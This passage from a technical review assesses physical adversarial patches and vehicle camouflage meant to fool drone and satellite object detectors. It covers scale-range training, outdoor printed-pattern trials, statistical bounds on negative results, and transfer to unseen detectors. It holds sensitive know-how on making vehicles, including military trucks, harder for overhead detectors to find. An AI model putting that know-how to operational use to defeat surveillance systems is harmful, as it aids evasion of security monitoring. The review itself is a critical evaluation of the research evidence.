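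A year later, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, widened the training range step by step. They used the same classifier and 15 target classes, sorted into three groups by how easily a patch could produce them. The simulated camera was either always 7 units from the patch or at a random distance within a range around 7. Each patch had the same amount of training.

| Training distance | Easiest classes | Middle classes | Hardest classes |
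|---|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

*Success rate from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole range of test distances, from Lennon and colleagues. The units of distance are arbitrary.*

Each wider range raised the average in all three groups, and the largest gain came from the first small step away from a single distance. This is the clearest evidence that training over a continuous range works. But the wider ranges also bring the camera closer. The patch appears 75% wider at 4 units than at 7, and Fendley and colleagues' result suggests that training at large sizes helps by itself. Training from 7 to 10 units would show how much of the gain comes from breadth. The widest range, 4 to 10 units, is also modest for a drone, equivalent to climbing from 50 to 125 metres.

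Lennon and colleagues also found that larger patches did better than smaller ones, even within the range used for training. Training over a range therefore raises success at small sizes, but not to the level reached at large ones.

### Grouping pixels into larger cells

If small images lose fine detail, a designer can keep the software from relying on it. The method in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* sorts the pattern's pixels into groups and gives every pixel the average colour of its group. It assigns each pixel to the group with the smallest

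D = √(ω · d_s² + d_c²),

where d_s is the distance from the pixel to the group's centre, d_c is the difference in colour and ω sets the weight of position against colour. The software repeats the grouping in every round of the optimisation, so the borders between groups can move. It also shares each pixel's correction with the whole group, which prevents single pixels from drifting into speckle.

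On photographs of people, the best grouped patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for Thys and colleagues' patch and 92.2% for random noise. The grouping has to be part of the optimisation, because average precision was 30.6% when the researchers grouped the pixels of a finished patch instead.

The lead over the older patch is less secure than it looks. The best patch has 3,600 groups, and a second one with 4,000 groups but otherwise the same settings reached only 22.2%. That difference in groups should hardly matter, but it changed the result by six points, while the second patch led the older one by less than three. Both new patches came from a sweep through dozens of settings, so luck may have contributed. The digital test also did not vary the patch's size on its own, although the method was meant to make the patch resistant to resizing.

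The laboratory test with cardboard figures varied the camera distance from 2 to 9 metres. The grouped patches were stronger than the older one at most distances, but all the computed patches tended to lose effect as the camera moved away, with large spikes at some distances. Larger cells seem to slow this loss but not prevent it.

### Clothing for changing drone views

*VFACamou* reports the largest benefit from training at several sizes. In a digital test, Faster R-CNN missed 93.0% of people wearing the pattern when the pattern was trained at four sizes, and 59.0% when it was not. If the four sizes produced all of this 34-point gain, they mattered more than most other design choices.

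There are reasons to doubt that they did. According to the paper's conclusion, the training strategy covers changes in viewpoint and posture as well as distance, so switching it off may have removed more than the variation in size. The success rate counts everyone the detector missed, but the comparison includes no figure for people in ordinary clothes and no separate results for each size.

The range of scales is also narrow. It runs from 0.30 to 0.45, a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to a drone climbing from 40 to 60 metres. The simulated camera was only 2° to 18° above the horizontal. At 18°, a drone 40 metres up is about 120 metres away along the ground, and its camera views the person mainly from the side.

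For a physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone at varying distances. They report success rates for five detectors at several confidence thresholds but give no altitudes, so readers cannot tell whether the wearer's size in the footage stayed within the trained range.

### Does the failed patch refute the idea?

Hartnett and colleagues' findings seem to contradict these results, since random resizing between half and double size did not noticeably improve their patch. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because they used an established attack method and ran 150,000 rounds of optimisation. They suspect that even with far greater resources, it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make patches that work under a wide range of real conditions.

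But the test was weak. The researchers describe random resizing for only one of their eight patches, the smaller of the two made for the satellite detector. That detector's mean average precision was just 0.05 on clean images, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model from the organisers of the competition that supplied the images. With the patch, it fell to 0.00, which leaves no room to show an improvement from random resizing. The researchers also do not report how the patch did at each size with and without random resizing.

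The resizing experiment also differs from a change of altitude. Hartnett and colleagues shrank either the patch or the picture and left the other alone, as happens when someone prints a pattern at the wrong size or puts it on a larger vehicle. When a drone climbs, the panel and the vehicle shrink together in the image. The experiment still suggests that a pattern's effectiveness can depend on a precise match with its surroundings.

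The outdoor failure is even less informative about training over a range, because the printed patch was far outside the trained sizes of 80 to 320 pixels (half to double of 160). With Shrestha and colleagues' simulated camera, a print 1.2 metres wide would cover that many pixels only from about 3 to 11 metres up, and most of the filming took place at 122 metres. Training also favoured large sizes, because the scale factor was drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of the rounds enlarged the patch. Log-uniform sampling would have split the rounds evenly between enlarging and shrinking.

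The patch was also trained with a loss that rewarded any detector error, and it acted mainly as a decoy that filled its own area with false boxes. A pattern that lowers the detector's scores for one vehicle may respond differently to a change of size. The experiment shows that adding random resizing to an attack is not always enough to make it robust. It leaves open whether a pattern designed to hide a vehicle, trained at its true physical size over the relevant heights, would be robust.

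### What a wide range costs

A pattern that has to work at the highest altitude can use only the detail that the camera still records there. The same simulated camera has a ground sample distance of 7 cm at 50 metres and 70 cm at 500 metres. Over that range, the width of a 2-metre panel falls from 28 pixels to 3, which leaves room for little more than a choice of colours.

The designer can add finer shapes for lower altitudes, but the coarse ones remain visible there. A patch of colour that fills one pixel from 500 metres is 10 pixels wide from 50 metres, and a network may respond to it quite differently. The designer has to use optimisation to find shapes that work at both sizes or accept a compromise.

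The drawbacks of such compromises are well documented for rotation. Fendley and colleagues found that patches trained over wider ranges of angle had a higher average success rate but a lower peak. In Lennon and colleagues' experiments, patches trained only upright succeeded close to 100% of the time when upright, except for the hardest classes, but failed as soon as they were rotated. Patches trained at every angle for classes of middling difficulty succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at all angles. Neither study gives comparable figures for widening the range of sizes, so a similar drop in peak success is likely but unproven for scale.

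Shrestha and colleagues measured how much less effective decals become when they must work under many conditions at once. They computed a separate decal for each of 24 views from almost directly overhead, then compared these with decals computed for all vehicles, heights and placements together. The target was SegFormer-B0, a model that labels pixels.

| Decal | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
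|---|---|---|
| One for each view, printable colours | 100% | 26% |
| One for all views, printable colours | 42% | 3% |
| One for each view, any colours | 100% | 47% |
| One for all views, any colours | 58% | 7% |

*From Shrestha and colleagues' test on 24 near-overhead views.*

A decal fitted to one view made the model miss much of the vehicle around it, while a shared decal had little effect beyond the area it covered. The researchers ruled out poor generalisation to new vehicles as the explanation, because a shared decal did hardly better on its own training images. The single-view results are an upper limit, because the researchers tested those decals on the same views they were computed for, without simulated printing. The comparison also changes vehicle, placement and height at once, so it can't show how much of the shared decals' lower effectiveness comes from height alone.

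The same study comes closest to continuous-scale training on overhead images. Its simulated camera took pictures at nine heights from 20 to 60 metres, each shifted at random by up to 2 metres, so the heights covered nearly the whole range. One decal still lost almost all its effect at the greatest heights. Two weaknesses in the training may explain part of this. The researchers left out views in which the vehicle or its roof covered too few pixels, and most of those would have been from high up. They also set the blur for a height of 40 metres instead of adjusting it to each picture.

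A pattern can work as well or better when the target appears smaller in the image, because the detector also has less detail to recognise. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on roadside pedestrian detectors, filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away. Under good lighting, the detectors remained stable over their usual ranges without the attack. With it, Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector were fairly reliable close up but got worse at medium and long distances, while two YOLO models mostly stayed below 0.5 confidence across the whole range. The study attributes the trend to the target covering fewer pixels. An assessor therefore needs to know the detector's accuracy without the pattern at each distance.

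### From drone to satellite

Claims of robustness to distance are often based on tests over a short range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and treats 1.5 metres as far range. Dividing the largest tested distance or size by the smallest makes such claims easier to compare.

| Work | Range | Largest ÷ smallest |
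|---|---|---|
| *VFACamou* | 0.30 to 0.45 of original size, in training | 1.5 |
| Lennon and colleagues | 4 to 10 units of distance, in training | 2.5 |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | 0.5 to 1.5 m, in testing | 3 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 19 to 63 m, in testing | 3.3 |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Half to double size, in training | 4 |
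| *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* | 2 to 9 m, in testing | 4.5 |
| *AdvSerial* | 5 to 30 m, in testing | 6 |

A satellite's black-and-white image at 30 cm per pixel is 5.4 times coarser than a drone image at 5.6 cm per pixel, and its colour image at 1.24 metres per pixel is 22 times coarser. Only *AdvSerial* covers a 5.4-fold range, with a pedestrian never more than 30 metres from the camera. Shrestha and colleagues' full set of rendered images reaches 25 cm per pixel in distant, tilted views, but their tests used only vehicles that covered at least 900 pixels. At 25 cm per pixel, that is 56 square metres, far more than a truck would show.

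None of these studies trained or tested one pattern of fixed physical size at both drone and satellite resolutions. Researchers could do this in simulation with fairly little effort by rendering the same painted truck at ground sample distances from 5 to 50 cm and comparing the pattern's success rate at each with that of a plain panel of the same size. Until someone publishes such a test, a pattern's success against a drone at 40 metres is no reason to expect it to work against a satellite.

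## Testing printed patterns outdoors

Few researchers have printed a pattern, put it on a real vehicle and photographed it from high above. In 2023, when most work on aerial detection was still digital, Lian and colleagues described physical attacks as scarce. A test reported as "physical" may also be much easier than this. In their 2022 benchmark, for example, Lian and colleagues photographed printed patterns and pasted the photographs into an existing aerial image. This tests the printer and the camera, but not the distance, placement or light of a real scene. The "real world" test in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) consists of 4,032 phone pictures of 1:12 model cars.

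Du and colleagues filmed full-size vehicles from above, as did Hartnett and colleagues. Shrestha and colleagues used toy vehicles, but their trial belongs in the comparison because they calculated what its negative result could rule out.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Camera | Tenth floor, 40 m; drone, 60 m | Drone, mostly at 122 m | Close-up photographs, equivalent to 12–49 m |
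| Print | Roof panel of 1.19 × 0.84 m, or strips on the ground | Squares of 1.22 m and smaller prints | Decal equivalent to 2 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures of cars | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet trained on simulated images |
| Material | 7,351 video frames | 22 video sequences | 24 pairs of photographs |
| Result | Scores fell by 25% to 80% | No frame in which a pattern worked | No success in the 21 pairs that counted |

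All three studies compared vehicles with and without the pattern. None included a control print of the same size, so any effect they found includes the effect of covering or surrounding the vehicle.

### Cars on a side street and in a car park

Du and colleagues printed their patterns on coated paper and tested them on three cars, which they call Grey, White and Blue. They had full access to the detector and had computed the patterns on images of the street and car park where they ran the tests. They chose these conditions, which are close to ideal for an attacker, to measure the worst case for the defender.

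The footage totals just under five minutes at 25 frames a second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the thousands of frames amount to eleven separate tests, each with a different combination of car, layout, light and movement. The film of the street without patterns lasts only 21 seconds and was the baseline for cars in sun, in shade and in motion, so part of the measured effect may come from other differences between the films.

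The digital tests at the same two sites show how much of the effect survived printing and filming.

| Site and layout | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m, roof panel | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, 40 m, ground strips | 22% | 81% | Grey 57%, White 25% |
| Car park, 60 m, roof panel | 51% | 88% | Blue 79%, Grey 49%, White 25% |

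*Average reduction in the objectness score. The outdoor figures are 1 minus the objectness score ratio (OSR) from Du and colleagues' trial.*

On the side street, the roof panel worked as well outdoors as it had in the digital test. The strips, which depend on the car being parked in exactly the right place, lost much more of their effect.

The car park result is weak evidence that the computed pattern works better than a random one. In the digital test, a random panel lowered the scores there by 51% (29% in simulated weather). Outdoors, the computed panel lowered them slightly less than that on Grey and much less on White. A printed random panel might have done as well, or it might have lost most of its effect outdoors too.

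Grey and White were both stationary and in the sun at both sites, which allows a rough comparison of heights. The reduction for Grey fell from 75% at 40 metres to 49% at 60 metres, and for White from 72% to 25%. Height is a likely cause, but the camera, surroundings and pattern also changed. Blue does not fit the trend, with a reduction of 79% at 60 metres. It was the only car in the shade at that site, and its scores were visibly lower even without a panel. Shade alone is unlikely to explain Blue's result, because on the street it made no difference to Grey and only a modest one to White.

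An OSR sets limits on the share of frames in which the detector found a car, though it doesn't give the share itself. If White scored 0.9 on average without a panel and the user's threshold is 0.5, its OSR of 0.746 in the car park means an average score of 0.67 with the panel. No score can exceed 1, so the detector must have found the car in at least 34% of frames to reach that average. On the same assumptions, the OSR of 0.197 on the shaded street means an average of 0.18, so the detector can have found the car in at most 35% of frames, which would still be about nine boxes a second.

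### Two papers, one set of measurements

Woo and Lee seem to confirm these results. They printed patterns on the same type of paper and filmed three vehicles under their control on a side street and in a car park.

But this is almost certainly the same trial. All eleven OSR values in their outdoor table match those of Du and colleagues to the third decimal place, for the same light and movement. Their 5,225 frames for the street are the sum of the 4,699 frames with patterns and 526 without in the earlier paper, and their 2,126 frames for the car park are the sum of its 1,084 and 1,042. The heights, frame rate and car colours are also identical, and the table's caption cites Du's paper.

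Woo and Lee's digital results do appear to be new, so their comparison of digital and outdoor performance uses two different sets of patterns, their own on the computer and Du's on the cars. Their main conclusion, that strips work better digitally and roof panels work better outdoors, still holds because Du and colleagues had found the same with a single set. Woo and Lee's abstract is more misleading, because its OSR range of 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof panel outdoors leaves out the car park, where the ratio was as high as 0.746.

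The duplication has already affected how others read the evidence. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du's paper as showing that patterns transfer to the physical world, and Woo and Lee's as an independent study that found a large gap between digital and physical results. They therefore use the same eleven measurements as evidence both for and against transfer. Comparing papers' captions, sample sizes and results before counting them would help avoid this problem.

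### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the American research organisation RAND, tested their patterns on a property in the Californian desert. They fixed patterns to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route, and a drone photographer followed the Jeep as it drove. The sun caused glare on the bodywork, the wheels threw up dust, and trees sometimes covered part of the vehicle. The researchers ran all four detectors on the footage and found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

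Hartnett and colleagues then tried to find out where the patterns had stopped working. When they digitally pasted a pattern into a picture of the desert, it worked, so the scenery was not the problem. They also photographed the prints up close with a phone. The detector drew many false boxes on the prints and none on a plain white wall, so printing had not destroyed the patterns either. But when they photographed the Jeep with several prints attached, again with a phone, the false boxes did not appear, so something other than the drone's height was making the patterns fail. The team suspects differences in scale and light.

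The false boxes matter because these patterns acted mainly as decoys, drawing boxes to themselves and away from nearby objects. Hartnett and colleagues point out that attaching such a pattern to the Jeep would not hide it, since a pattern that worked perfectly would cover the Jeep in boxes. They attached it to see the pattern against many backgrounds. The trial therefore tests whether a printed pattern affects a detector at all, and only indirectly whether it can hide a vehicle.

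Their digital results show the same problem. The table gives mean average precision and mean average recall for two of the detectors, both averaged over several overlap thresholds.

| Pattern | Aerial cars: precision | Aerial cars: recall | Humvee: precision | Humvee: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Random, 160 pixels | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Computed, 160 pixels | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
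| Random, 320 pixels | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Computed, 320 pixels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

*From the digital tests by Hartnett and colleagues. The Humvee images came from a low-flying drone.*

On the Humvee images, the smaller computed pattern hid few vehicles from the detector. It cut precision from 0.71 to 0.14, but recall only fell from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still drew a box on nearly every Humvee it had found before, along with many false boxes elsewhere. If a detector draws one correct box and 20 false ones, its precision is below 5%, but an analyst who checks every box will still find the vehicle.

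The scoring rules count up to 100 boxes per image, whatever their confidence, so the confidence of the correct boxes may have fallen without affecting recall. A user who ignored low-confidence boxes might then have missed some of the Humvees. The 100-box limit also complicates the result for the larger pattern on aerial pictures of cars, where recall fell to 0.01. The pattern may have stopped the detector from finding the cars, or it may have produced enough false boxes to fill the limit. A random pattern of the same size also cut recall, to 0.38.

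In December 2022, RAND published a second account, apparently of the same filming, that differs from the first. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) reports that the patterns disturbed the detectors when the drone was low but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres). In its example at that height, the detector drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, so an analyst would still have seen the Jeep marked. A strict overlap rule could count this as a missed vehicle, whereas Hartnett and colleagues were looking for false boxes on the pattern and missing boxes nearby. This difference may explain why only one account reports an effect.

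Zhang and colleagues also write that the digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero on all three detectors they discuss. In a footnote, they define "detection rates" as mean average precision. With the larger pattern, the Humvee detector's mean average precision fell to 0.02, but its recall was still 0.73.

### What 21 failures can rule out

Shrestha and colleagues printed a decal to scale, put it on die-cast vehicles and photographed each one with and without it from the same position. They worked indoors and on a driveway, under three kinds of light. They had planned to calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but they assembled the frame wrongly, so they worked out the equivalent height from each model's known length and its length in the picture. In 21 of the 24 pairs, this height was within the range they had simulated. RetinaNet found the vehicle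 in every picture from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

No successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If the decal works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 21, this gives 0.133. If the true rate were higher than 13.3%, a test like this one would fail completely less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be anything from zero to 13.3%. (A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 14% here.)

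In simulation, the decal succeeded in 12.1% of views from almost directly overhead. That rate is below the bound, so the physical test does not rule out that the decal works as well in reality as in the simulator, but it also provides no evidence that the decal works.

| Independent attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 12.1% |
|---|---|---|
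| 7 | 34.8% | 41% |
| 21 | 13.3% | 7% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost zero |

*Calculated from the formula above.*

If the attempts were independent, as the table assumes, three more failures would have excluded the simulated rate. But the 21 pairs were photographed from only seven camera positions, each under three kinds of light. Shrestha and colleagues account for this in their analysis of the confidence scores by treating the seven positions as the independent units. If the three pictures from each position always had the same outcome, the test would amount to seven attempts and the bound would be 35%. The correct bound is somewhere between 13% and 35%.

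A test is underpowered if it has a poor chance of detecting an effect that exists. With seven independent attempts and a true success rate of 12.1%, there is about a 41% chance of seeing no successes and missing the effect.

The bound also depends on which pairs of pictures are counted. Shrestha and colleagues excluded three pairs because the equivalent height was too low. One of these contained the session's only success, in which the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. The exclusion was legitimate because it was based on height rather than outcome, and they report it openly. The detector had found the vehicle in two of the three excluded pairs, and including those two would give one success in 23 attempts and raise the bound to about 19%.

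The confidence scores are better evidence than the bound. In six of the seven positions, the decal lowered the average score by at most 0.011, and in the seventh by 0.150. A decal that was close to working would probably have lowered the scores more often, even if they stayed above the threshold. This decal seems to have had very little effect on RetinaNet in these pictures.

The trial is weak evidence about the gap between digital and physical tests, because the computed decal had hardly any effect even in simulation. Over all the simulated views, RetinaNet missed 5.1% of vehicles with the computed decal and 3.4% with an ordinary one. At a true rate of 5.1%, 21 independent attempts to hide a vehicle would all fail about a third of the time. Measuring the difference between 5.1% and 3.4% would take thousands of photographs.

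The decal had done much better in simulation against models that label pixels, but the physical test could not check this. Without a decal, the pixel-labelling model outlined the toy vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24 pictures, which left almost nothing to attack. Shrestha and colleagues recommend checking the model's performance without a decal before a session instead of afterwards. They also ask readers not to cite their bound as a limit on what would happen with full-size vehicles outdoors.

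### Why the trials disagree

Height explains part of the disagreement. Du and colleagues' panels had less effect on Grey and White from 60 metres than from 40, and Zhang and colleagues saw an effect only up to about 30 metres. Most of the desert footage came from 122 metres, where a print would be a third as wide in pixels as from 40 metres with the same camera. But height cannot explain all of it, because the prints on the Jeep also failed in the phone picture, and the toy trial showed no effect at heights equivalent to 21 to 49 metres.

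The results differed because of how the designers prepared for the printed size, not because of the size itself. The squares on the Jeep measured 1.5 square metres, larger than the 1-square-metre roof panel that worked on the cars. Du and colleagues computed their pattern at roughly the printed size, with random changes of angle and light. Hartnett and colleagues printed their satellite pattern about 40 times too narrow and used no random changes for most of their patterns.

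The detectors also differed in how well they suited their scenes. Du's detector gave the parked cars scores above 0.9 before the patterns were added. In the desert, the detector trained on satellite images sometimes mistook the Jeep for a haul truck or a building. According to Zhang and colleagues, the detectors still drew a box around the Jeep in most frames without a pattern, whatever label they gave it. The Humvee detector suited the desert best, because the same operator had filmed its training images in similar terrain, but the patterns computed for it hid almost nothing even digitally. The desert trial therefore never tested a pattern already shown to hide vehicles against a detector suited to the desert.

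Hartnett and colleagues defend the poor match as realistic, because many users will run a lightly adapted public model on unfamiliar scenery. Their point about detectors in practice is reasonable, and it makes the trial a useful warning against expecting a pattern to work in a new place without preparation. But the trial is a weak test of what a well-prepared attacker could do.

Shrestha and colleagues' decal had to meet stricter requirements than Du and colleagues' panels. It had to suit a whole fleet of vehicles instead of cars at one known site, and it could use only colours that a particular printer could reproduce, arranged to look like an ordinary cargo marking. Such restrictions reduced the success rate against a pixel-labelling model from 4.2% to 0.1% in a matched pair of simulations with smaller decals. The researchers also tested the physical decal on the bed of a toy pickup, although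 they had computed it for a roof.

The trials also measured different things. Du and colleagues report average scores, which can fall a long way without hiding a car. Hartnett and colleagues looked through frames for visible errors, so they would not have noticed a drop in the Jeep's score from 0.95 to 0.6. Shrestha and colleagues counted lost boxes. However, these different measures do not fully explain the difference between the first and third trials. On the toy vehicles, the average score fell by only 0.024, whereas even the least successful panel on a real car lowered it by a quarter.

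The results are therefore compatible. A panel computed for a known detector, at the right size and for a known place, can weaken detection from a few tens of metres up. The other trials relaxed one or more of those conditions and found little or no effect. But the evidence that such panels work comes from one trial with three cars, and Woo and Lee's paper adds nothing to it. Hartnett and colleagues claim more broadly that adversarial patterns pose no serious threat to overhead detection. The negative results do not justify that claim, and the team acknowledges that other attacks or settings might give different results.

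### Conditions that the trials left out

None of these trials used satellite images. Du and colleagues' highest camera was 60 metres up, although they present their results as a threat to the analysis of satellite imagery. In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, their roof panel would cover only about 4 by 3 pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work from operational distances, but they inferred this from patterns trained at the wrong size and did not measure a minimum.

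None of the trials put a printed pattern on a full-size military vehicle. They used ordinary cars, a civilian Jeep and toy pickups, and the Humvee appeared only in digital tests. A military truck has room for a larger panel, but its shape, paint and load differ from a car's, and an army may have trained its detectors specifically to find such trucks.

The tests were also done in mild weather. Du and colleagues filmed in sun and shade, but only simulated rain, snow and fog on a computer. Most of the prints were on paper, and no one tested how their colours would change over weeks outdoors.

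Du and colleagues could have filmed the same cars during the same flights with a plain sheet and a random print as controls. This would have been the most useful addition to their tests and one of the easiest.

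## Testing against detectors the designer has not seen

Du and colleagues had full access to the detector whose scores their printed panels lowered. White-box results like this show roughly the best that a pattern can do, but someone hiding a truck from an enemy rarely knows the enemy's model and has to rely on a pattern designed against one model also working against another.

### What models have in common

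A pattern designed against one detector is likely to work on another when both rely on the same features. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) placed small coloured squares all over pictures of twin-engined jets and recorded where they lowered a detector's confidence most. The results were similar for three detectors, with the most sensitive areas on the wings and the front and centre of the fuselage. A pattern that disturbs those areas may work on all three.

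But the three detectors were also trained on the same collection of overhead images. Such overlap is common in "black-box" tests. In the gradient-calibration study, Liang and colleagues tested their paint on several unseen detectors, but these were all pretrained on COCO, as was the detector used to compute the paint. A detector that an army trains on its own images may learn different features, so these tests probably overstate how well camouflage transfers. The overstatement is smaller if the army has only lightly adapted a public model, as Hartnett and colleagues expect many users to do.

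Patterns often fail to transfer to other detectors because the optimisation also exploits quirks of the model it runs on. Some of these quirks come from the model's structure. In digital tests on image classifiers, Mei and colleagues found that faint changes to an image transferred poorly between convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods, and transformers, which compare all parts of it with one another. But changes computed for one ResNet network worked well on larger and smaller networks in the same family.

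### Twenty backgrounds and twenty detectors

Mei and colleagues also published transfer results for the printed backgrounds from *CBA*. They ran each of the 20 detectors on photographs of the model aircraft on all 20 backgrounds, not just the one computed for that detector. The table shows some of the results.

| Background computed for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5n | YOLOv5m | Faster R-CNN | Swin Transformer |
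|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background pattern | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

*Average confidence of each detector for the 18 aircraft, from Mei and colleagues. An aircraft scoring below 0.2 counts as undetected.*

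Transfer between two detectors can work in only one direction. The background optimised against YOLOv5n made YOLOv2 miss every aircraft, while the one optimised against YOLOv2 had no effect on YOLOv5n. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is because optimisation can succeed against a weak model without finding anything that would fool a stronger one.

YOLOv2 missed every aircraft on 18 of the 19 backgrounds computed for other detectors. Any busy background might have done the same, so without a plain-sheet control it is unclear whether this is transfer. For YOLOv5m, the YOLOv2 background serves as a rough control. Average confidence was 0.89 with that background and 0.39 with the YOLOv5n background, so the drop probably comes from the pattern.

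Faster R-CNN did worse on the background optimised against SSD than on the one optimised against Faster R-CNN itself, so a white-box result is an upper limit on the attack's effect only if the optimisation went well. The results also vary widely, which is another reason to distrust best cases. Lian and colleagues' 2022 benchmark reports that average precision fell by up to 87.86% in white-box tests and up to 85.48% in black-box ones. Each figure is the maximum of many, so the gap of about two percentage points does not show how much less effective a design will usually be against an unseen detector.

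A designer can make a pattern more likely to fool an unseen detector by optimising it against several detectors at once, so that it gains little from exploiting the quirks of any one. Another method is to use altered copies of a single detector. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of driving scenes, describes both. It also reports that patches trained on low-resolution images usually do poorly in high-resolution scenes, so a change of camera can make a pattern fail even if the detector stays the same.

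### One decal design in two palettes

The most careful transfer test on overhead images is simulated. Shrestha and colleagues optimised decals on one pixel-labelling model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet, then tried them on nine other models. One of these, CLIPSeg, marks whatever a text prompt describes, and was tested with three prompts, making 13 test conditions in all.

The researchers tested the effect of limiting a decal to colours that a real printer can produce. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. They then optimised one decal with a palette taken from the chart and another with evenly spaced screen colours, known as a colour cube. The other seventeen recorded settings were identical. They ran each optimisation from three random starting points and used an ordinary decal of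 the same size as the control.

| Model | Hidden by ordinary decal | Net success, colour cube | Net success, printer colours | Change | Do the runs separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 48.2 | 60.2 | +12.0 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 17.5 | 20.1 | +2.5 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 (white-box) | 0.1% | 10.5 | 14.6 | +4.1 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | No |
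| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.4 | 3.2 | −0.3 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 | +0.5 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 22.7 | 10.8 | −12.0 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 16.6 | 4.4 | −12.2 | Yes |
| RetinaNet (white-box) | 3.4% | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.2 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 2.3 | 1.6 | −0.7 | Barely |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.7 | −1.0 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 2.5 | 0.7 | −1.8 | Yes |

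*Net success is in percentage points, averaged over three runs and calculated from Shrestha and colleagues' figures. The last four models are detectors. Some changes differ by 0.1 from the columns because of rounding.*

The thirteenth condition is missing because CLIPSeg found no vehicles at all with the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", even without a decal.

The runs "separate" if all three with one palette beat all three with the other. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate completely, so chance would produce a separation in about one row out of ten. The runs separated in seven of the twelve rows, not counting Faster R-CNN, where the gap was only 0.04 points. The palette therefore has an effect, but its direction depends on the model.

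Net success did not exceed 2.6 points on any detector in the first run, with either palette, and peaked at 2.9 in later runs. This includes RetinaNet, the detector the decals were made for and to which the designers had full access. Because the decals hardly worked even on RetinaNet, these results are little evidence of how well they transfer to other detectors.

Among the pixel-labelling models, net success fell from 14.6 points on SegFormer-B0 to 1.7 on SegFormer-B2, even though B2 is a larger version of B0 trained on the same simulated images. Net success was highest on DeepLabv3, an unrelated model that the designers had not used and that found only about a quarter of the vehicles to begin with. Success seems to have depended more on how weak a model was than on how closely it resembled the one used for the optimisation.

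Shrestha and colleagues also show how a failed attack can make a model look safer than it is. When they first optimised a decal directly against UPerNet-Swin-T, a fault in the optimisation kept its success rate to 0.5%, which could have been mistaken for immunity in this type of network. After they changed the loss and the way the software chose colours, the rate rose to 5.9%. The revised decal did slightly better on the related ConvNeXt model than on UPerNet-Swin-T, with a net success of 6.0 points compared with 5.6.

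### Why printable colours sometimes helped

The researchers first suspected that duller colours kept the optimisation from relying on detail that the camera would lose. They tested this on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more palettes. With eight inks, the success rate stayed between 14% and 15% when the colours were up to twice as vivid as the printer's, and fell to 10% when they were half as vivid. The success rate also showed no trend as the number of inks varied from 3 to 32.

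The choice of hues mattered most. Three palettes had the same number of inks as the printer's and about the same lightness and vividness, but randomly chosen hues. Their success rates were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Repeating the optimisation with an unchanged palette typically changed the rate by less than two percentage points. The printer's colours happened to work well on SegFormer-B0, for unknown reasons.

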